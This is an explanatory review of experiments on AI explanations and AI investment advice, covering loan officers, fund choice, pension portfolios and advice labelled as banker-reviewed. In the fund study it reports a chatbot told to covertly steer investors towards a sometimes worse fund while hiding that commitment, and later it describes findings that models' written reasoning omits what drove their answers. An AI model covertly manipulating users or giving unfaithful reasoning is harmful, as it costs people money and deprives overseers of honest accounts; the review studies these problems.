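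A compromise is to let people choose what to ask. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) gave participants in a loan-approval task a menu of questions, such as which features most influenced the current prediction. A menu could suit an officer who wants to follow up one detail, but she has to realise that the question is worth asking, which Chan's participants failed to do. The system could instead show the relevant explanation automatically. For example, when an officer records that an applicant spent two years in training, the screen could immediately show how much the employment gap had added to the score. The officers most able to use the explanation would then see it, without it filling everybody else's screen.

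The wording of the invitation to read an explanation matters less if officers cannot decline it. If they can, Chan's results suggest that a financial label would attract more of those whose pay depends on repayment. A lender could misuse this by also leaving demographic factors out of the explanation, so that officers read it comfortably and learn nothing about discrimination. Chan's design varied the wording of the invitation separately from the content of the explanation, so a neutral heading such as "main reasons for this score" could still lead to a complete list.

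Pay tied to repayment has advantages that Chan's experiment was not designed to measure. At the small-business lender that Chen and colleagues studied, officers' soft information became more valuable when they were judged on the quality of their loans as well as the number. A bank probably shouldn't give up that benefit just to make officers more curious about fairness, especially as many people on fixed pay ignored the explanations too. It could instead send the evidence on race and gender to somebody whose bonus doesn't depend on the loan. Chan suggests giving auditors access to explanations, or requiring that explanations be used in particular cases.

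A bank could borrow the design of the investment game to test whether explanations are changing its officers' own judgement. Officers would assess a set of old applications with known outcomes before they start using the system, and the same set again some months later, both times without the AI. They would also rate their confidence in each answer. If their answers now matched the model's more often but were no more accurate, the bank would know that using the system had changed their judgement without improving it.

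## Do written reasoning and disclosure protect people who take investment advice?

Disclosure has done little to protect people from bad investment advice in the few experiments that have tested it. In 2026, investors followed a chatbot's advice to choose the worse of two funds just as often when they knew that their bank had a financial interest in their choice as when they did not. A short written rationale did not measurably change how far South Korean savers followed AI pension advice. Customers of a German savings bank followed identical advice more often when they read that a banker had worked on it with the AI. This reassured them but did not help them judge the advice.

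### Two funds, one of them always better

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment run on Prolific in April and May 2026. Investors received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. Each investor chose one fixed amount to put into an index fund every period, and the rest went into an account that paid no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

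She then chose between two providers whose funds tracked this same index. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the fund's final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For an investor who puts in x units per period:

final value = (x − purchase fee) × (1 − management fee) × growth of the index

The last term is the same for both providers, so for any given amount invested, one of them is better however the market moves. An investor who puts in 45 units keeps 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with B, before any growth. With 100 units, she keeps 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. A is better up to 66 units and B from 67. The worse provider for her amount is a dominated option, so choosing it is a mistake whatever her attitude to risk.

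Some investors could consult a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers gave it the fees and the amount the investor had chosen. When they tested it with a neutral question, it identified the better provider 99% of the time. In the experiment, a random draw decided which provider it would promote. The researchers told it to steer undecided investors subtly towards that provider, to keep each answer to three short sentences, and never to mention that it was committed to one side.

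Other investors chatted with a human adviser, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the randomly assigned provider. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants, but a smaller group said they worked as financial advisers.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
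| Chatbot from the investor's bank, with its interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |
| *No advice* | *63.7%* | *63.7%* |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Lay advisers had clearly smaller effects in the same directions. Only 200 investors met a professional adviser, so the evidence on professionals is more limited. Professionals were nearly as effective as the chatbots at selling the worse fund, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

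The same chatbot can therefore help or harm investors, depending on its instructions. At these rates, investors as a group do better with the neutral chatbot than without advice only if it promotes the better fund more than about 55% of the time. A bank that earned more from the expensive fund might well promote the better one less often than that.

Investors in the experiment had little reason to think hard. Picking the wrong fund cost them at most about 9 pence on average, while the adviser stood to gain £2.50. People choosing a fund for thirty years of retirement saving might check the fees more carefully, although real savers also buy funds that are worse than close substitutes. The researchers also ran the groups on different days, so participants differed somewhat between groups. However, adjusting for participants' backgrounds barely changed the results, and the fund to promote was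 drawn at random within each group.

Greubel and colleagues doubt that financial literacy is enough to protect people. Investors who put in 67 units or more scored higher on financial literacy, on average. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose the better fund, but fewer than half did when either chatbot promoted the worse one. However, many people seem to have picked the provider with the lower management fee, which happened to be the right choice for large amounts. Only 28.1% of those who invested less chose correctly without advice. The chatbot may therefore have led some people to abandon a rule of thumb that happened to work, not a sound calculation.

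### Telling investors that the bank has an interest

Investors who used the bank's chatbot read that another participant, playing their bank, would receive a bonus whose size depended on which provider the investors chose. They did not learn how big the bonus was or which provider would trigger it. The researchers expected this warning to make people more sceptical, but it had no detectable effect.

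When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of investors who had read the warning chose the better one, compared with 34.4% of those who had not. The margin of error allows for a benefit of up to about 9 points, which would still be small compared with the 29-point drop caused by the bad advice. The warning's effect is hard to isolate because the chatbot's provider also differed between the two groups. Some people may have trusted a bank's chatbot more than an anonymous one, which would have hidden a small increase in caution.

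A vague warning gives an investor little to act on. She might reasonably guess that the chatbot recommends whichever fund pays the bank, but she still doesn't know whether that fund is good for her. If she ignores the advice, she has only her own judgement, which was right 64% of the time. In this experiment, ignoring the advice would have helped her when the chatbot promoted the worse fund and harmed her almost as much when it promoted the better one.

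Warnings that only reduce trust are more useful where conflicted advice is usually bad. Greubel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which insurance agents in India recommended dominated products that earned them commission, and brokers sold the more expensive of two otherwise identical securities. Savers who meet advisers like these would gain on average from being more suspicious, but they would gain more from knowing which product pays the adviser, because they could then compare it with an alternative.

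More explicit disclosure may not work either. Greubel and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, in which persuasive chatbots led people to choose sponsored products more often. Explicitly disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect. The products were not investments, but the result makes it harder to blame the failure in the fund experiment entirely on vague wording.

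Disclosure rules for AI mostly don't cover conflicts of interest. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, generally requires firms to tell people that they are interacting with an AI, but it doesn't require firms to say whose interests the system serves. An investor could be told at the start of every chat that the assistant is an AI and still not know why it favours one fund.

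Financial law regulates the advice itself as well as what firms say about it. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, firms that give investment advice must act in the client's best interests, manage conflicts and check that a product is suitable. Firms also may not pay staff in ways that encourage them to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a similar limit applies to programming an AI to favour a product. In the United States, brokers cannot satisfy the equivalent rule, Regulation Best Interest, through disclosure alone.

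The researchers propose a "dominance screen", in which a firm would check, before making a recommendation, whether another available product offers the same benefits and pays at least as much in every outcome. If so, the firm could recommend the worse product only after recording a fact about the customer that reverses the ranking. In the experiment, the check would have taken one line of arithmetic per fund. Real products are harder to compare, and a firm could avoid the screen by selling a fund that tracks a slightly different index.

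They also suggest using customer feedback to detect bad advice, since people were less satisfied with the chatbot when it promoted the worse fund. But the difference was small. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with the neutral chatbot averaged 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A bank would struggle to identify bad advice from ratings like these, particularly if it had no honest version of the chatbot for comparison.

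### What the chatbot said that worked

The chatbots didn't succeed by wearing people down, since most investors sent only one message, and investors sent about as many messages to human advisers as to the AI. Greubel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to sort the arguments in the transcripts, and two human reviewers agreed with its labels in 90% of a small sample.

Both human and AI advisers mainly recommended a provider and talked about fees. A clear recommendation had the strongest link with success. Investors who received one were about 35 percentage points more likely to choose the promoted fund, after adjustment for the other arguments and for whether the adviser was human. Almost 91% of the AI conversations used fees as an argument, compared with 80.5% of the human ones, but using fees did not itself predict success. Because the argument was so common, it is hard to tell from the data how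 well advice without it would have worked.

Human advisers used weaker arguments more often. Some talked about returns or performance, although both funds tracked the same index. Arguments about risk were equally irrelevant, and the advisers who used them tended to be less successful.

Because of the fee structure, an adviser could say something true in favor of either fund. For an investor who puts in 100 units per period, B is better. A chatbot promoting A could correctly tell her that she would save 4 units on every purchase, or 24 over the whole plan, and she could check this on the screen. But A's higher management fee would cost her more than she saved, leaving her with about 22 units less on average at the end than B would. She has to combine both fees with the amount she is investing to see this, and a friendly sentence about one fee makes that calculation seem unnecessary.

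An explanation can therefore be entirely true, relate to the customer's own situation and still lead her to the wrong product. Checking each statement wouldn't protect her, because the explanation leaves out what she needs to see, in this case the final value of the same investment with the other provider.

The AI's advantage over human advisers stayed at nearly 10 points after the researchers adjusted for the types of argument, so these explain little of it. Tone and readability didn't explain it either. AI advice was longer and more analytical, while human advice was more varied, more positive in tone and slightly easier to read.

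The researchers then asked GPT-5 mini to rate how persuasive each adviser was on a scale from 1 to 9, without telling it whether the adviser was human or which fund was better. AI advice averaged 6.22 and human advice 4.73. Each extra point on the scale was associated with a 6.6 percentage point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund. In the conversations for which language scores were available, adjusting for this rating reduced the gap between AI and human advisers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2.

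This supports the idea that the AI argued better, but it doesn't identify what "better" means. GPT-5 mini was also rating text it had written itself, and may have given its own style higher scores. Ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another company, gave similar results, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so some of the AI's advantage may come from their beliefs about AI. An experiment could separate the effect of those beliefs from the effect of the arguments by attaching different labels to identical messages.

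### A short rationale for a pension portfolio

The fund experiment gave no group a recommendation without reasons, so it can't show what the chatbot's reasons added. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared recommendations with and without reasons among 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55. All of them bore the investment risk in their workplace pensions, so the task resembled a choice they already faced.

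Participants first divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns and risk. They then saw their choices next to a portfolio described as coming from an AI system, and could revise their own. A computer simulation of their retirement savings determined a bonus of between 500 and 30,000 won.

The researchers randomly divided people into four groups of 100, combining two portfolios with two ways of presenting them:

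| | Percentages only | Percentages and a short rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive portfolio | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Conservative portfolio | Group 3 | Group 4 |

GPT-4 Turbo's aggressive portfolio put 60% of the money into the five riskiest products, while GPT-4o's conservative portfolio put 20% into them. Both were leading models when the experiment took place in spring 2024, and participants did not know which one had advised them. The rationale was a paragraph explaining how the portfolio balanced stability against return and why it put little or no money into some products.

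Neither portfolio was simply right, so the researchers measured influence instead of accuracy. They placed every portfolio on a line between the two recommendations:

position = (A − C) · (P − C) / ‖A − C‖²

A, C and P are lists of each product's share of the aggressive, conservative and participant's portfolios, respectively. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the bottom of the fraction is the squared distance between A and C. The conservative portfolio has position 0 and the aggressive one position 1. With just two products, if C held 20% in stocks and A held 60%, a participant with 30% in stocks would be at 0.25.

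People who received the aggressive advice ended up 0.37 higher on this scale than those who received the conservative advice, which means the two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did.

| Measure | Gap between the two recommendations | Gap it caused in final portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the five riskiest products | 40 points | 13.7 points |
| Money in the two safest products | −20 points | −7.7 points |
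| Expected yearly return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | 6.3 points | 2.1 points |

After seeing the advice, 81% of people changed their portfolios, and 95% of those who did moved towards the advice, typically about halfway. The advice changed how much risk they took but did not detectably change their expected return per unit of risk.

The rationale made no reliable difference. The figure was 32% without it and 41% with it, and a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in six (p = 0.179). The data are compatible with the rationale having no effect and with it making advice considerably more influential. The rationale was also a paragraph of generic remarks about diversification, so it is a weak test of what a modern chatbot can write about a customer's own circumstances.

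Some savers misjudged their own portfolios, and the rationale could not correct this. After deciding, 27% said that their first portfolio had offered both a higher expected return and lower risk than the AI's. The researchers calculated that this was true of only 3%. Those who were mistaken changed their portfolios as much as everybody else but closed only about 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. They may have formed the belief afterwards to justify ignoring the advice. But the screen also compared the two portfolios product by product, without showing the overall risk and return of either. Adding those figures might help these savers more than adding text would, and it would be easy to test.

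### Saying that a banker took part

Firms also describe the people behind the advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this at a large German savings bank in 2021, before most customers had used a chatbot. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

In the first stage, 27 bankers each assessed ten real loans, saw an AI's estimate of the risk and then gave their final recommendation. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Across all loans, the bankers were on average 3 points less accurate than the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

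In the second stage, research assistants recruited customers in two branches and gave them €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. At least a tenth of the customers would receive the real outcome of one of their decisions. Customers decided alone, saw the advice and decided again. A random draw assigned them to one of three descriptions of where it came from:

- an AI (45 customers in the final analysis)
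- a banker who had worked with an AI (42 customers)
- a banker, with no mention of the AI (43 customers)

The last two groups received identical advice. The AI's own advice differed from it on some loans, but on four of the ten, both the recommendation and the risk category were the same. On those four, customers' final decisions matched the recommendation 79.2% of the time when they read that a banker had worked with the AI, and 68.3% when they read that the advice came from the AI alone. The third group relied on the advice about as much as customers who knew the banker had used an AI.

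Hiding the AI did not make the advice less convincing, which suggests that customers did not value the combination of human and machine skills. A follow-up online experiment indicated that people were persuaded by emotional trust in the source rather than by a belief that the advice was better. The effect was stronger for riskier loans, where people may have wanted reassurance most.

According to Yang and colleagues, this reassurance benefited customers because the advice was fairly good. Both versions were right about seven of the ten loans. Suppose a label makes people follow 11 more recommendations in every 100 without helping them choose which ones to follow. They make between four and five more correct decisions if the recommendations are right 70% of the time. At 40%, they make about two fewer, even though the sentence about the banker is just as reassuring.

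The descriptions were not perfectly matched. For example, customers who read about an AI learned how accurate it was, while those who read only about a banker learned that he would gain if they invested well. The online experiment minimized these differences and had consistent results. However, the field experiment was small, and most of its customers had probably never taken advice from an AI.

People may find a human source reassuring and still find an AI's text more convincing. This could explain why customers preferred a banker's involvement even though the chatbot succeeded against human advisers. The bank tested a description of who gave the advice, while in the fund experiment the humans also had to write their own arguments. A bank could combine a human source with AI text by having a chatbot write the advice and telling customers that a banker had approved it, which might be very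 persuasive whether or not the advice was good.

Human involvement can also make decisions worse. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), Sele and Chugunova found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its recommendations, but the resulting decisions were less accurate. These people were themselves the human in the loop, whereas the German customers read about someone else's involvement. In both experiments, people accepted the AI's output more readily when a human was involved, even though this didn't make it more accurate.

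A more informative label would describe what the reviewer did. "A banker has reviewed this recommendation" could mean that the banker spent an hour on the case or only clicked a button. The bank could also disclose how often its reviewers change the AI's advice and whether those changes turn out to be right. In the German study, bankers departed from the AI on about three recommendations in ten, with no measurable gain in accuracy, and an honest label would have included both facts.

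### When the written reasons are not the real ones

Few studies have directly tested written reasoning in financial advice. The pension experiment compared advice with and without a rationale, but the rationale was a short, fixed paragraph. No experiment described here gave investors a model's full step-by-step reasoning and measured whether they became better at rejecting bad advice.

The closest evidence is the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang. People gained less from knowing a fact that the AI lacked when they also saw the AI's reasoning, and least when that reasoning was extensive. If investors respond the same way, a longer explanation could make a saver less likely to act on something only she knows, such as a plan to buy a house next year.

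Displayed reasoning may also leave out what produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the questions were not about finance, but the results are a reason not to treat written reasoning as a complete record of how a model reached its recommendation.

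The fund chatbot is an example of the same problem. It recommended a provider because its instructions named that provider, and it produced the arguments about fees afterwards. Investors saw only those arguments. The model's written reasoning might have included the instruction, but a bank with something to hide would be unlikely to display that reasoning. An auditor who could read the chatbot's instructions would find the bias quickly, without having to interpret its explanations.

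Even when there is no hidden motive, a tidy rationale can make a model's advice seem better grounded than it is. Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used the portfolio it gave most often. The aggressive portfolio came up in 32 of the 100 answers, and the conservative one in only 16. They then picked a rationale at random from the answers that gave the chosen portfolio. A saver who read it could not have known that the same model usually recommended a different portfolio.

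A firm could show her this by asking the model the same question many times and reporting the range of answers, such as "between 10% and 35% in high-risk products". This form of uncertainty display would warn her not to rely much on the exact figures. It would not reveal a consistent bias, because a chatbot instructed to promote one fund would promote it every time.

Firms can also test whether a chatbot's stated reasons affect its advice by changing one fact about the customer and asking again. Greubel and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Ross and Lo, which found that language models giving investment advice may rely too heavily on the customer's risk tolerance and respond little to other relevant characteristics. If a chatbot tells a 60-year-old that her portfolio reflects her age, but recommends the same portfolio when she enters 30, age was not the reason. Customers could run this test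 themselves, but a firm or regulator could run it on thousands of invented customers before anyone receives the advice.
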